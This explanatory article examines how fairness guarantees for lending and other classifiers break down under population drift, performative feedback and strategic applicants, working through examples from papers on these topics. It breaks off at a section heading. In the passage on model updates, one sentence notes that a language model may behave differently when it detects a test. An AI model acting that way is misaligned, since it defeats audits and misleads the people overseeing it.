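# Can provable fairness guarantees survive strategic users and adaptive AI agents?

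## What a fairness guarantee promises, and what it takes as fixed

Algorithmic fairness is a field of statistics and machine learning that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use programs that learn from past cases to predict whether someone will repay a loan, perform well at work, fall ill or reoffend. These programs can make more mistakes about one group than about another. Researchers define measures of that difference, build methods that keep it small, and sometimes prove that it will stay below a stated limit. Most of these proofs rely on a standard statistical assumption that the people the program will judge resemble the people in its data.

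Suppose a lender wants to treat good borrowers in two groups alike. It uses records of past applicants to adjust its approval rule and obtains a certificate that, among people who would repay, the approval rates of the two groups differ by at most 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. A year later, some applicants have learned what the rule rewards, some borrowers have struggled under the interest rates the lender assigned them, a new branch has brought in customers from another region, and the software vendor has shipped an update. The mathematics behind the certificate is still correct, but it applied to last year's applicants and rule, so the difference may now exceed 2 points.

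A year is a short wait by industry standards. Liu (2026) notes in *Fairness Drift* that US mortgage lenders had to use credit scoring models from the early 2000s until regulators approved replacements in 2022.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier uses features, which are recorded facts about a person such as income and payment history. The label is the outcome the lender wants to predict, here whether the applicant repays. Many classifiers first compute a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance of repayment, and then approve everyone above a threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Lenders commonly set the threshold for prime loans at 620, a score at which 82 percent of people did not default on any account.

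Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would repay, and the lender approves | 720 | 450 |
| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| Would default, and the lender approves | 60 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves, which is 90 percent in both groups (720 of 800 in group A and 450 of 500 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of eventual defaulters whom the lender approves, which is 30 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. The group gap is the difference between two groups in the chosen rate.

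Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, regardless of the label. The lender approves 78 percent of group A and 55 percent of group B, so it fails by 23 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and the lender meets this requirement exactly. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and the lender fails it because those rates differ by 10 percentage points.

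The choice among these criteria affects a lender's profit. For a lender that breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers repay, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a single threshold for all races would keep 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. They also warn against treating any such criterion as a "proof of fairness". A score that relies on a proxy for race and a score that uses only wealth can produce identical statistics, so no test on those statistics can tell them apart.

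Calibration applies to scores, before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated if, among the people who receive 0.7, about 70 percent repay. But a lender can satisfy this criterion by giving every member of a group the group's average, as Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) explain in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. If everyone in group B receives 0.5, the score is perfectly calibrated for the group, but the lender can't use it to tell the group's 500 good borrowers from the others.

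Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within every subgroup in a large collection of possibly overlapping subgroups. For each subgroup S in the collection and each score v, the share of people in S with score v who repay must lie within a small tolerance of v. Suppose 100 people in group B have a score of 0.7 and 70 of them repay, so the score is calibrated for them as a whole. Fifty are salaried workers, of whom 45 repay, and 50 are self-employed, of whom 25 repay. If both subgroups are in the collection, the score is miscalibrated for both.

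Calibration and equal error rates are incompatible outside special cases. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a forecaster gives a rain probability of 0.8 for ten days in one city and 0.2 for ten days in another, and it then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly, yet on sunny days they were much further off in the first city than in the second.

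### One distribution in two places

Hardt and colleagues assumed that the lender knows the true statistics of its population. A real lender has only a sample, and later theorems deal with that. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, state the requirement in a form that most static guarantees share. With the symbols spelled out, it reads:

Pr over S ~ Dⁿ of [ gap_D(f_S) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

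D is a distribution: a full account of how often each combination of features, group and label occurs. S is a sample of n people, each an independent draw from D. The method turns S into a classifier, f_S. The term gap_D(f_S) stands for the group gap that this classifier would show across everyone whom D describes. For equal opportunity it is

gap_D(f) = | Pr_D(f = 1 | Y = 1, group A) − Pr_D(f = 1 | Y = 1, group B) |

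where f = 1 means approval and Y = 1 means repayment. The tolerance ε is 0.02 for the lender above. The remaining symbol, δ, is the chance of an unlucky sample, here 0.05. It is not a share of applicants: in the unlucky case the gap exceeds 2 points for the population as a whole, and the lender has no way to tell from the certificate that this has happened.

D appears twice in the statement. Under "Pr" it is the source of the data, and under "gap" it is the population the classifier will judge. Because both uses share one letter, the claim that the two populations are the same never appears on a separate line that somebody could check.

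The proofs depend heavily on this identity. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) takes any existing score, sorts the scores of known repayers within each group, and sets each group's threshold at one of the sorted values. If no scores are tied and a lender sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores, the share of future repayers who fall below it follows a known probability distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores. FaiREE uses this to compute the chance that each pair of thresholds breaks the limit, and keeps only the pairs for which that chance is at most δ. At least one valid pair exists once each group's sample has at least log(δ/2) / log(1 − ε) repayers, or 183 for a 2-point gap at 95 percent confidence.

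With 183 repayers, the formula secures a pair of thresholds that are each set at the highest score in the sample, so the lender would approve almost nobody. For thresholds that approve about 80 percent of repayers, the lender would need roughly 3,000 repayers per group, according to a normal approximation.

Both papers call their guarantees distribution-free, meaning that they hold for any distribution D, as long as D doesn't change. The ranking argument works because a future repayer is as likely as a past one to land at any given rank, and that stops being true once future repayers come from a different distribution.

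A fairness adjustment can fail because of the data used to fit it, even if the population stays the same. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one standard threshold adjustment across eight evaluations. Among 14 cases with an initial gap above 20 points, the adjustment narrowed the gap in nine. Each of the five failures reversed when the study either required a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. Those failures concern the sample drawn from D, while what follows concerns changes in the population that D describes.

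### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a notation for populations that react to a model. θ stands for the numbers that specify the model, such as its weights. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of features and outcomes that arises once model θ makes the decisions.

The paper illustrates the idea with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a hypothetical lending version, people with a certain favorable feature repay with probability 0.7 + 0.1θ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ for them. Before the bank relies on the feature, θ is 0 and 70 percent of these people repay. The model that fits this data has θ = 0.2 and predicts 0.7. Once the bank deploys it, 72 percent repay. The prediction matched the old data but is 2 percentage points too low for the new data, because using the model changed the repayment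 rate.

In the static case, D(θ) is the same distribution for every θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this as a map with sensitivity zero, where sensitivity bounds how far the distribution moves when the model changes by a given amount. The lender has a proof that gap_D₀(f_θ) ≤ ε, where D₀ is the distribution behind the original data, and wants to know whether gap_D(θ)(f_θ) ≤ ε. In the static case, these two inequalities are the same, provided nothing else has changed.

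The proviso matters because the map describes only the effect of deploying the model, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress. They also stress that the map has no memory, so the same model yields the same distribution whenever the lender deploys it. The map doesn't account for recessions or migration, which can move a population away from D₀ even if people ignore the model completely.

### What can move

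People can change the features that a decision rule uses. An applicant who learns that the rule rewards low card balances may pay off the cards for a month before applying. Theorists model this behavior as a game called strategic classification. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from another effect at the same bank, where a high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, which itself makes default more likely. The bank could perhaps handle the interest effect by predicting default at each possible rate. They consider the applicants' adjustments harder to handle because these break the correlations that the model learned.

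The interest rate example shows how outcomes can change. Small effects like this can accumulate. *FairSense* (2025) simulates a lender whose feedback loop drives two groups apart until the lender violates demographic parity. Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to any model. Liu studied property tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where officials had long valued cheap homes at a higher fraction of their sale price than expensive ones. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while prices in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. Assessed values stay fixed between reassessments, so the cheap homes became less over-assessed as their prices rose. The slope that measures the unfairness, where zero is neutral, went from −0.46 in 2017 to −0.38 just before the 2020 reassessment, although no assessed value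 had changed. Drift can therefore also reduce a disparity, and an auditor who arrived afterwards might have mistakenly credited the algorithm.

The evidence for lending itself is more limited. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the gap in true positive rates by race ranged from about 1 to 8 points across test years, but the largest swings coincided with a recession that the study simulated. These results show that a gap certified to stay within 2 points could exceed that limit, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

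The mix of people who take part can change even if no individual does. Suppose four fifths of group B's good borrowers are salaried, with a true positive rate of 95 percent, and one fifth do gig work, with a rate of 70 percent. The group's rate is 90 percent. If gig workers come to make up half of its good borrowers, the rate falls to 82.5 percent under the same rule. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 surgical records of US veterans and tracked the models' performance through 2023, over 1.74 million cases in all. The population did shift in that time, with the share of cases involving female patients rising from 7.6 to 11.5 percent. Fairness gaps by race and sex also changed, though the study does not show that the changing mix caused this.

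Finally, the AI system itself can change. Davis and colleagues also updated their models whenever overall calibration slipped, as a careful hospital would, and the updates restored fairness in some periods and worsened it in others. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) hold the population fixed and let the owner swap the model. An earlier approach in effect forbade the owner to change anything, but here the auditor is given the class of models the owner might switch to and looks for those with the same demographic parity gap as the audited one. A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so the rule that was audited can differ from the rule in use even without an update.

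Regulators' review requirements depend more on elapsed time and changes to the system than on changes in the population. According to Liu, New York City requires a bias audit of hiring algorithms every year, and the European Union requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Colorado's 2024 act tied impact assessments to both elapsed time and system changes, but the 2026 act that replaces it drops the assessments. EU providers must also collect performance data after release, but the law does not specify what finding should trigger a review.

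### What it means for a guarantee to survive

A claim that a guarantee survives such changes can mean that the same bound still holds, that only a weaker bound holds, or that the bound holds but the reason for wanting it no longer applies.

The same bound would be 2 points both before and after. Some evidence suggests that time alone need not break it. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) adjusted income classifiers to satisfy demographic parity on US census data from 2014. The classifiers lost a little accuracy over the next four years, but their parity held through 2018. Classifiers adjusted in the same way could fail to satisfy parity when moved from one state to another. These results are measurements, not theorems, and the people surveyed had no reason to react because no loan or job depended on the predictions.

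A weaker bound allows for how much the population has changed. In the simplest version, let τ_A be the largest change in the probability of any event among group A's good borrowers, and define τ_B likewise for group B. Loan approval is one such event, so each group's true positive rate changes by at most its own τ, and the new gap is at most ε + τ_A + τ_B. For the shift toward gig work above, τ_A is 0 and τ_B can be as large as 0.3. The certified limit on the gap therefore rises from 2 percentage points to 32, although group B's true positive rate fell by only 7.5 points. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful to a regulator. Deriving a tighter one requires knowing what kind of shift has occurred. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives bounds for particular kinds of shift and compares them with census data, using hypothetical policies that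 apply a 2014 rule in 2018 or one state's rule in another.

The original bound can also hold exactly but be worth much less. Suppose the lender charges high interest rates, and the people it refuses borrow from firms that charge even more. These rates push a fifth of group B's good borrowers into default: 90 of the 450 the lender approved and 10 of the 50 it refused. The lender had approved 360 of the 400 who still repay, so the true positive rate is still 90 percent and the gap is still zero. The 100 people whom the high rates pushed into default drop out of the calculation because they no longer count as good borrowers.

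Calibration has the same weakness. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that when forecasts influence outcomes, algorithms that keep their forecasts calibrated as data arrive end up performatively stable: no other model does better on the data that the deployed model produced. They need not end up performatively optimal, meaning that another model might have had a lower loss on the data that it would have produced. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence to any algorithm whose average loss is, in the long run, no higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This result holds however the data depend on the deployed model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, and a lender whose interest rates cause exactly the defaults it predicted can be at one.

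## Applicants who change their features at unequal cost

When a lender publishes its approval rule, applicants learn what to change. Similarly, a school admissions office could use the number of books in a household to predict how well a child will do, at least until parents find out and buy books just to raise the count. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives this example and describes the behavior as a game between an institution and its applicants. Most later theory on strategic applicants builds on this game.

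### The game

1. The institution publishes a rule f. For features x, f(x) is 1 if the institution would accept the applicant and −1 if it would not.
2. Each applicant sees the rule and may change their features from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′).
3. The institution applies the rule to the changed features.

The applicant's utility is f(x′) − c(x, x′). The best response, Δ(x), is the change that makes this as large as possible:

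Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [ f(x′) − c(x, x′) ]

Acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, so applicants who would otherwise be rejected make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, as long as it costs less than 2. Everyone else keeps their original features.

The institution's payoff is the probability that it classifies an applicant correctly, Pr[ h(x) = f(Δ(x)) ], where h(x) indicates whether the applicant is truly qualified. Since h depends on the original features, changing them doesn't make an applicant more qualified, so every change in this game is manipulation.

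The institution moves first, but it can predict how applicants will respond and allow for it. Suppose qualified people are those who score 0.6 or more, and everyone can raise their score by up to 0.2. A threshold of 0.8 then accepts exactly the qualified people, because everyone who starts at 0.6 or above can reach it and nobody else can. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues extended this to "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is the value of the new features minus the value of the old ones, as with the books. They proved that, given enough labeled examples, their algorithm finds a rule whose accuracy is as close as the institution likes to the best that any rule could achieve against strategic applicants. For arbitrary costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

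The perfect threshold of 0.8 depends on everyone having the same reach.

### One threshold, two groups

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) keeps the same game but makes changing features more costly for one group. Its main example is the SAT, a US college admissions test, where families who can pay for preparation courses can raise their children's scores. Cost here means more than the money spent, because the same fee is a greater sacrifice for a poorer family. The paper also requires the institution to use one rule for everybody, because institutions can seldom set separate rules by group, especially where the law protects the group. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, so applicants will bear a cost of up to 1 to be accepted.

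In a simple example, two groups are the same size, and scores in both are spread evenly from 0 to 1. People at 0.6 or above are qualified. With effort equal to the value of one acceptance, members of group A can raise their score by 0.2 and members of group B by 0.05.

| Threshold | Accepted, A / B | Unqualified people who pass, A / B | Qualified people who pass, A / B | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
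| 0.6, before anyone reacts | 40% / 40% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60% / 45% | 33% / 8% | 100% / 100% | 12.5% |
| 0.65 | 55% / 40% | 25% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | 40% / 25% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 62.5% | 7.5% |

An auditor using the original scores would find no group gap of any kind at any threshold, because the two groups have identical scores and qualifications. Once applicants react, acceptance rates differ by 15 percentage points in every row, which is the difference between how much A and B can add to their scores.

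Equal opportunity still holds after the gaming at a threshold of 0.6, since every qualified person in both groups passes. But a third of A's unqualified members now pass too, which gives the lender a reason to raise the threshold. Raising it to 0.8 excludes them but also rejects B's qualified members who started between 0.6 and 0.75, leaving a gap of 37.5 percentage points in true positive rates. So a lender that had certified equal opportunity would violate it by defending against gaming. Equalized odds fails at every threshold except those that accept everybody or nobody. A lender that imposes a fairness constraint on the original data can even end up with a less fair rule than if it had imposed none.

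Hu and colleagues proved that this pattern of errors holds whenever B's costs are higher and B's true qualifying score is no higher than A's. Every threshold worth considering then lies between the one that classifies B perfectly and the one that classifies A perfectly (0.65 and 0.8 in the example). Anywhere in that range, the institution's only mistakes are to accept unqualified members of A and reject qualified members of B. The result doesn't depend on how the institution weighs the two kinds of error, and a version of it holds for many features at once if costs are linear.

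Where the threshold ends up within the range is less certain. In the example, raising the threshold rejects exactly as many qualified people in B as it stops unqualified people in A, so a lender that only counts errors has no reason to prefer 0.65 to 0.8. This indifference depends on costs being linear. Hu and colleagues showed that, with evenly spread scores, equal group sizes, proportional costs and equal penalties for both errors, the lender picks the lower end if each further point costs less than the last and the upper end if each costs more. Qualified people in B therefore do worst when the last few points are the hardest to gain.

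### When a subsidy backfires

Hu and colleagues found cases in which paying part of B's costs, an obvious remedy for errors those costs cause, leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the institution. In their main example, A's qualifying score is 0.4 and B's is 0.3, and each further point costs less than the last. Without a subsidy, the institution sets its threshold at about 0.398, which classifies everyone in B correctly but wrongly accepts people in A who started between 0.272 and 0.4.

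With a subsidy, the institution does best by paying about 44 percent of B's costs and raising the threshold to about 0.546. It then classifies A perfectly but rejects qualified people in B whose original scores were between 0.3 and 0.348. Those in B who are still accepted spend more than before, despite the subsidy. For example, someone with an original score of 0.35 used to spend 0.47 to reach the threshold and now spends 0.99, almost the full value of acceptance. Group A loses its undeserved acceptances and also has to reach a higher threshold.

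The theorem shows only that such cases exist, but they are not contrived. The uniform example contains one, if we ignore what the subsidy costs the lender. Suppose the lender pays three quarters of B's costs, so that B can also add 0.2, and sets the threshold at 0.8. The lender then makes no errors. If the threshold was already 0.8 before the subsidy, B gains a great deal, because the qualified members the lender used to reject now pass. If it was 0.65, all of B's qualified members already passed. Those who start between 0.65 and 0.8 used to pass without changing their features, and must now pay part of the cost of reaching 0.8.

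Hu and colleagues point out that an institution can avoid the paradox by promising to classify people as it did before the subsidy. They also prove that, for some costs, the institution and both groups would prefer that nobody could manipulate their features.

### What robustness costs qualified applicants

Error rates leave out what people spend to be classified correctly. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with the social burden, the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to pass:

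burden(f) = E[ min over x′ with f(x′) = 1 of c(x, x′) | y = 1 ]

The condition y = 1 restricts the average to qualified people, including those who would find the required changes too burdensome and give up. The social gap is B's burden minus A's.

Milli and colleagues proved that an institution can do better against strategic applicants than it would with the threshold that ignores gaming only if it imposes a higher burden. The threshold that earlier work treated as the solution, the most accurate one after everybody has reacted, is also the most burdensome of the sensible choices. Milli and colleagues argue for thresholds between these two. For instance, an aid agency that uses an algorithm to find disaster victims doesn't want to waste money on people who game it, but the victims may be the least able to change their data.

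If groups A and B have the same features but B's cost for every change is κ times A's, the social gap is (κ − 1) times A's burden. In the uniform example, κ is 4. At a threshold of 0.65, the burden is about 0.016 for A and 0.06 for B. At 0.8 it is 0.25 for A and 1 for B, so the average qualified member of B would have to spend the full value of acceptance to be accepted. The lender's error rate is 7.5 percent at both thresholds, so a lender that looks only at accuracy could choose 0.8 without noticing that the burden is 16 times what it would be at 0.65.

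A gap can open between groups even when raising a score by one point costs everyone the same. Milli and colleagues examined the credit scores that Hardt, Price and Srebro had used and found that, among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the threshold therefore puts more of the burden on Black borrowers. The study used real scores but had no data on what it takes to raise one, so it tried a range of assumed costs.

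### Applicants who have to guess the rule

All of this assumes that applicants know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly, but few lenders publish their rules. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey, reports that researchers have proposed several models of partial knowledge but none has become standard.

Keeping a scoring rule secret doesn't stop people from trying to work it out. In Germany, volunteers donated their own data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the credit score of SCHUFA, the national credit bureau. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that designs its rule as if applicants will know it but keeps it secret, so applicants must estimate it from the results of people they know. The paper defines the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate,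 minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule.

Small mistakes about the threshold can have large effects, because people who manipulate their features move only as far as they think they must. In the uniform example, suppose the threshold is 0.8 but group A believes it is 0.79. That belief is wrong about only 1 percent of scores. But members of A who start between 0.6 and 0.79 stop at 0.79 and fail, and those between 0.79 and 0.8 fail because they think they already pass and don't move. The share of A's qualified members who pass therefore drops from 100 to 50 percent. If they had guessed 0.81, almost all would have passed after moving slightly farther. If only B makes the mistake, its rate drops from 62.5 to 50 percent and the gap widens to 50 points. If both groups make it, the gap disappears, because only people who started at 0.8 or higher pass.

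Keeping the rule secret can occasionally reduce the lender's errors, if applicants' mistakes cancel the lender's own. Ghalme and colleagues give conditions under which secrecy must increase those errors, and in those cases they recommend publishing the rule. In experiments on a large set of loan requests, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from.

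*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) studies groups that learn about a lender's rule from their own members. A group with no record on some feature can't discover how much weight the lender gives it, so its cautious members put no effort into improving it. For example, salaried workers might learn how the lender treats steady income and tax returns, while gig workers learn how it treats irregular earnings. In this model, changing a feature can raise an applicant's true quality, and the lender picks the rule that produces the largest total improvement across the two groups.

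The rule that maximizes total improvement can still lower one group's true quality. It adds together the changes that would help each group most, and these changes can conflict when effort on one feature also moves others. If one group responds much more strongly, the rule mostly suits that group and can push the other in a harmful direction. Bechavod and colleagues show that neither group's quality can fall if the groups have similar costs, or if what they know barely overlaps. They also bound the difference in improvement between the groups by a measure of how differently they perceive the same rule.

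Lower costs can even become a disadvantage. In a model by Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, everyone sees the rule with random noise added. With a single feature of true weight θ, noise of standard deviation σ, and a cost of ½aΔ² for a change of size Δ, an applicant who takes the noisy signal at face value gains on average

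(θ² − σ²) / 2a

Group A has the smaller a. It gains more than B when the noise is smaller than the true weight and loses more when the noise is larger, because people who can change their features more easily put the most effort into changes that don't count. The groups do equally well at σ = θ, and the paper suggests that a lender interested in fairness choose a level of disclosure near this point. With one feature, however, nobody gains anything there.

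People who combine the signal with a prior belief do better because they largely ignore the signal when it is very noisy. The difference in net gains between the groups then stays bounded, and if their prior belief is vague enough, this difference is lowest at some intermediate level of noise. This result is compatible with the advice from Ghalme and colleagues to publish the rule, because they counted the lender's errors, while Avasarala and colleagues compared the groups' gains. Both groups still gain the most, on average, when they know the rule.

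### Imperfect responses on both sides

According to Podimata, most of the literature also assumes that people respond in exactly the best way, and standard algorithms can be brittle when they don't. The original paper gives some evidence that rough predictions are good enough. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that only approximated what spammers lose by changing a message. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were quite inaccurate. The test didn't separate people into groups, so it can't show whether a rule that is roughly right overall is also roughly right for both groups.

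The institution also has to know what changes applicants can make, and that can shift quickly, for example when language models make it easy to rewrite an application. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) studied applicants who each have up to k possible changes to choose from. They proved that any class of rules an institution can learn from ordinary data remains learnable from these applicants. When applicants arrive one at a time, the institution's worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of about log k if it sees their features before they change them, but about k if it sees them only afterwards. For 100 possible changes, these factors are roughly 5 and 100, ignoring constants. The bounds cover total mistakes, which could all fall on one group.

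*Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) models institutions and borrowers who imitate their peers instead of choosing best responses. Institutions set a medium or a high threshold. Good borrowers can leave their features alone or raise them at a cost, and bad borrowers can fake their features or truly improve. From time to time, a player compares results with another of the same kind and tends to copy that player if they are doing better. Rarely, a player tries a strategy at random.

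The simulated market had 100 institutions, 100 good borrowers and 100 bad ones. When borrowers could pass the medium threshold by faking, the market spent nearly all its time in a state where institutions used the high threshold, good borrowers spent effort to clear it, and bad borrowers faked and failed. When the researchers made the medium threshold impossible to fake, the market settled in a state everyone would want, where institutions used the medium threshold, good borrowers wasted no effort, and bad borrowers really improved.

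They then cut the number of institutions to 10 and raised the number of borrowers to 290, which is closer to a real credit market. Even with the threshold that nobody could meet by faking, the harsh state came back about 14 percent of the time. When there are few institutions, one institution's random switch to a high threshold can spread to all the others before better results elsewhere correct it, and borrowers then adapt to the new standard. Having fewer institutions doesn't always make the harsh state more common, because there are also fewer random switches. In one setting with a threshold that borrowers could meet by faking, the harsh state was most common with around 30 institutions.

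Accuracy hardly changed when the harsh state returned, so a lender that monitored only its error rate would have missed the return. All borrowers in this model face the same costs. If one group's costs were four times as high, the formula from Milli and colleagues implies that its qualified members would bear four times the burden while the high threshold lasted.

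## Why a fairness-constrained classifier can end up less fair than an ordinary one

A fairness constraint can cause gaming to widen the gap between groups, even when it is equally easy for everyone to change their features. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das et al., 2021) compares an ordinary classifier, which minimizes errors, with a fair classifier trained on the same data, which makes some extra errors in return for a smaller gap. Once applicants manipulate their features, the fair classifier can have the larger gap, an outcome known as fairness reversal.

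The lender in this model can use group membership in training but not in decisions about applicants, so both groups face the same rule. The fair classifier minimizes

(1 − α) × error + α × gap

where α is the weight on fairness, between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary classifier.

### Gaming works like a lower threshold

Suppose the lender accepts everyone whose score x is at least θ. Applicants have a budget B, the most they will spend on manipulation, and larger changes cost more. As before, the only people who change their scores are those below the threshold who can afford to reach it. The lender therefore accepts the same people as if nobody had manipulated anything and it had used a lower threshold:

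θ′ = the lowest x for which c(x, θ) ≤ B

For instance, if everyone can add 0.3, a threshold of 0.8 acts like one of 0.5. This lemma lets us use the original data to calculate the gap after gaming.

Suppose two groups are the same size and scores run from 0 to 1. Group A's scores have density 2x, so they cluster near the top, and group B's have density 2(1 − x), so they cluster near the bottom. The lender accepts a share 1 − θ² of A and (1 − θ)² of B, which makes the gap in acceptance rates

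(1 − θ²) − (1 − θ)² = 2θ(1 − θ)

The gap is largest, at 50 percentage points, when the threshold is 0.5, and it disappears if the lender accepts everybody or nobody. Suppose also that a person with score x repays with probability 0.02 + 0.8x, regardless of group. This probability reaches one half at a score of 0.6, which is the ordinary threshold. A fairness weight of about 0.21 moves the best threshold to 0.8.

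| Everyone can add | Ordinary rule acts like | Gap (points) | Errors | Fair rule acts like | Gap (points) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 48 | 29.2% | 0.8 | 32 | 32.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 30.0% | 0.7 | 42 | 30.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 48 | 32.4% | 0.6 | 48 | 29.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 42 | 36.4% | 0.5 | 50 | 30.0% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 58.0% | 0.2 | 32 | 42.0% |

The fair rule has the larger gap when people can add more than 0.2 but less than 0.8. Once they can add 0.8, both rules accept everyone.

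The two rules differ in who gets in by gaming. When people can add 0.3, the ordinary rule lets in those who started between 0.3 and 0.6, who make up 27 percent of A and 33 percent of B, so the gap narrows. The fair rule lets in those who started between 0.5 and 0.8, who make up 39 percent of A but only 21 percent of B, so the gap widens. The lender had reduced the gap by rejecting people just below 0.8, most of them in A, and they need the least effort to get back in.

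A stricter certificate doesn't help here. To keep the gap within 2 points, the lender would set the threshold at about 0.99, which accepts 2 percent of A and almost nobody in B. (A threshold of about 0.01 would also meet the limit but cause more errors.) If everyone could then add 0.3, the gap would grow from 2 points to about 43.

### The theorem and its conditions

Estornell and colleagues' main theorem applies to classifiers that set a threshold on one feature. It requires the cost of manipulation to rise with the size of the change, along with two "single crossing" conditions. As the score rises, the probability of being qualified must cross one half only once, from below, and A's share of the people at each score must cross A's share of the whole population only once. These conditions ensure that errors are lowest around a single threshold and that the gap has a single peak.

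Under these conditions, the fair classifier is less fair than the ordinary one over some range of budgets if and only if the fair classifier has the higher threshold. The theorem covers gaps in acceptance rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. For true and false positive rates, group membership must also add no information about qualification beyond the score. A's share is then measured among qualified people for true positive rates and among unqualified people for false positive rates.

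One lemma in the paper wrongly places the ordinary, accuracy-maximizing threshold where the probability of being qualified equals the population average. The correct probability is one half, as the proof shows. In the example above, the average is 0.42, so the lemma's rule would put the threshold at 0.5 and raise the error rate from 29.2 to 30 percent.

The proof tracks both thresholds as gaming budgets grow. If the fair threshold is higher than the ordinary one, it must start above the point where the gap peaks, because below that point a higher threshold means a larger gap. Gaming lowers both thresholds without changing their order, so the ordinary one is already below the peak when the fair one reaches it. From then on, the fair classifier has the larger gap until both classifiers accept everyone.

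If the fair threshold is the lower one, it must start below the peak, because otherwise the lender could raise it slightly and reduce both the errors and the gap. Gaming then only shrinks the fair classifier's gap, which stays below the ordinary classifier's at every budget.

A later version, *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2023), shows that if the fair rule has a higher threshold than the ordinary rule, it becomes the less fair of the two at some budget, even without single crossing. When the budget is just large enough for everyone to pass the ordinary rule, that rule's gap disappears, while the fair rule still rejects some people. This argument guarantees a reversal only near that point, and few lenders would keep a rule that accepts everyone. In the example, the reversal happens at a much smaller budget, when the ordinary rule accepts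 84 percent of A and 36 percent of B.

### When a fairness constraint raises the threshold

The lender could also narrow the gap by lowering the threshold. A second theorem in the 2021 paper shows that raising it is better, at least for some range of fairness weights, if the gap peaks at a lower threshold than accuracy does. This condition means that the advantaged group is overrepresented among people who only just pass.

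In the example, A makes up half of the population but 60 percent of the people who score 0.6. Lowering the threshold slightly from 0.6 would add errors and widen the gap. The lender would have to lower it below 0.4 to make the gap smaller than it was at the start, whereas raising the threshold reduces the gap immediately.

The higher threshold also protects the fair classifier against some of the errors that gaming causes. A third theorem covers the case where everyone above the ordinary threshold is qualified and nobody below it is. In that case, the fair classifier becomes the more accurate of the two once the share of people who can game the ordinary rule plus the share who can game the fair one exceeds the share who score between the two thresholds. With scores spread as in the example, this happens when people can raise their scores by just over 0.1. The table has the same turning point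 even though its labels are less clear-cut, and the 2023 paper proves that such a point exists without requiring clear-cut labels. A lender that compared only error rates might therefore conclude that its fairness constraint was working unusually well.

When there are many features, Estornell and colleagues call a fair classifier more selective if it accepts only some of the people the ordinary classifier accepts. They proved that, under two common kinds of cost, a more selective classifier becomes less fair than the ordinary one at some budget. When fairness is measured by the gap in acceptance rates, they showed that the best fair classifier is more selective only if the fairness weight is small enough. With a larger weight, it starts to accept people whom the ordinary classifier rejects and whose features are more typical of the disadvantaged group. Lenders that want a little more fairness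 without losing much accuracy are therefore the most exposed.

### How often reversal happens in data

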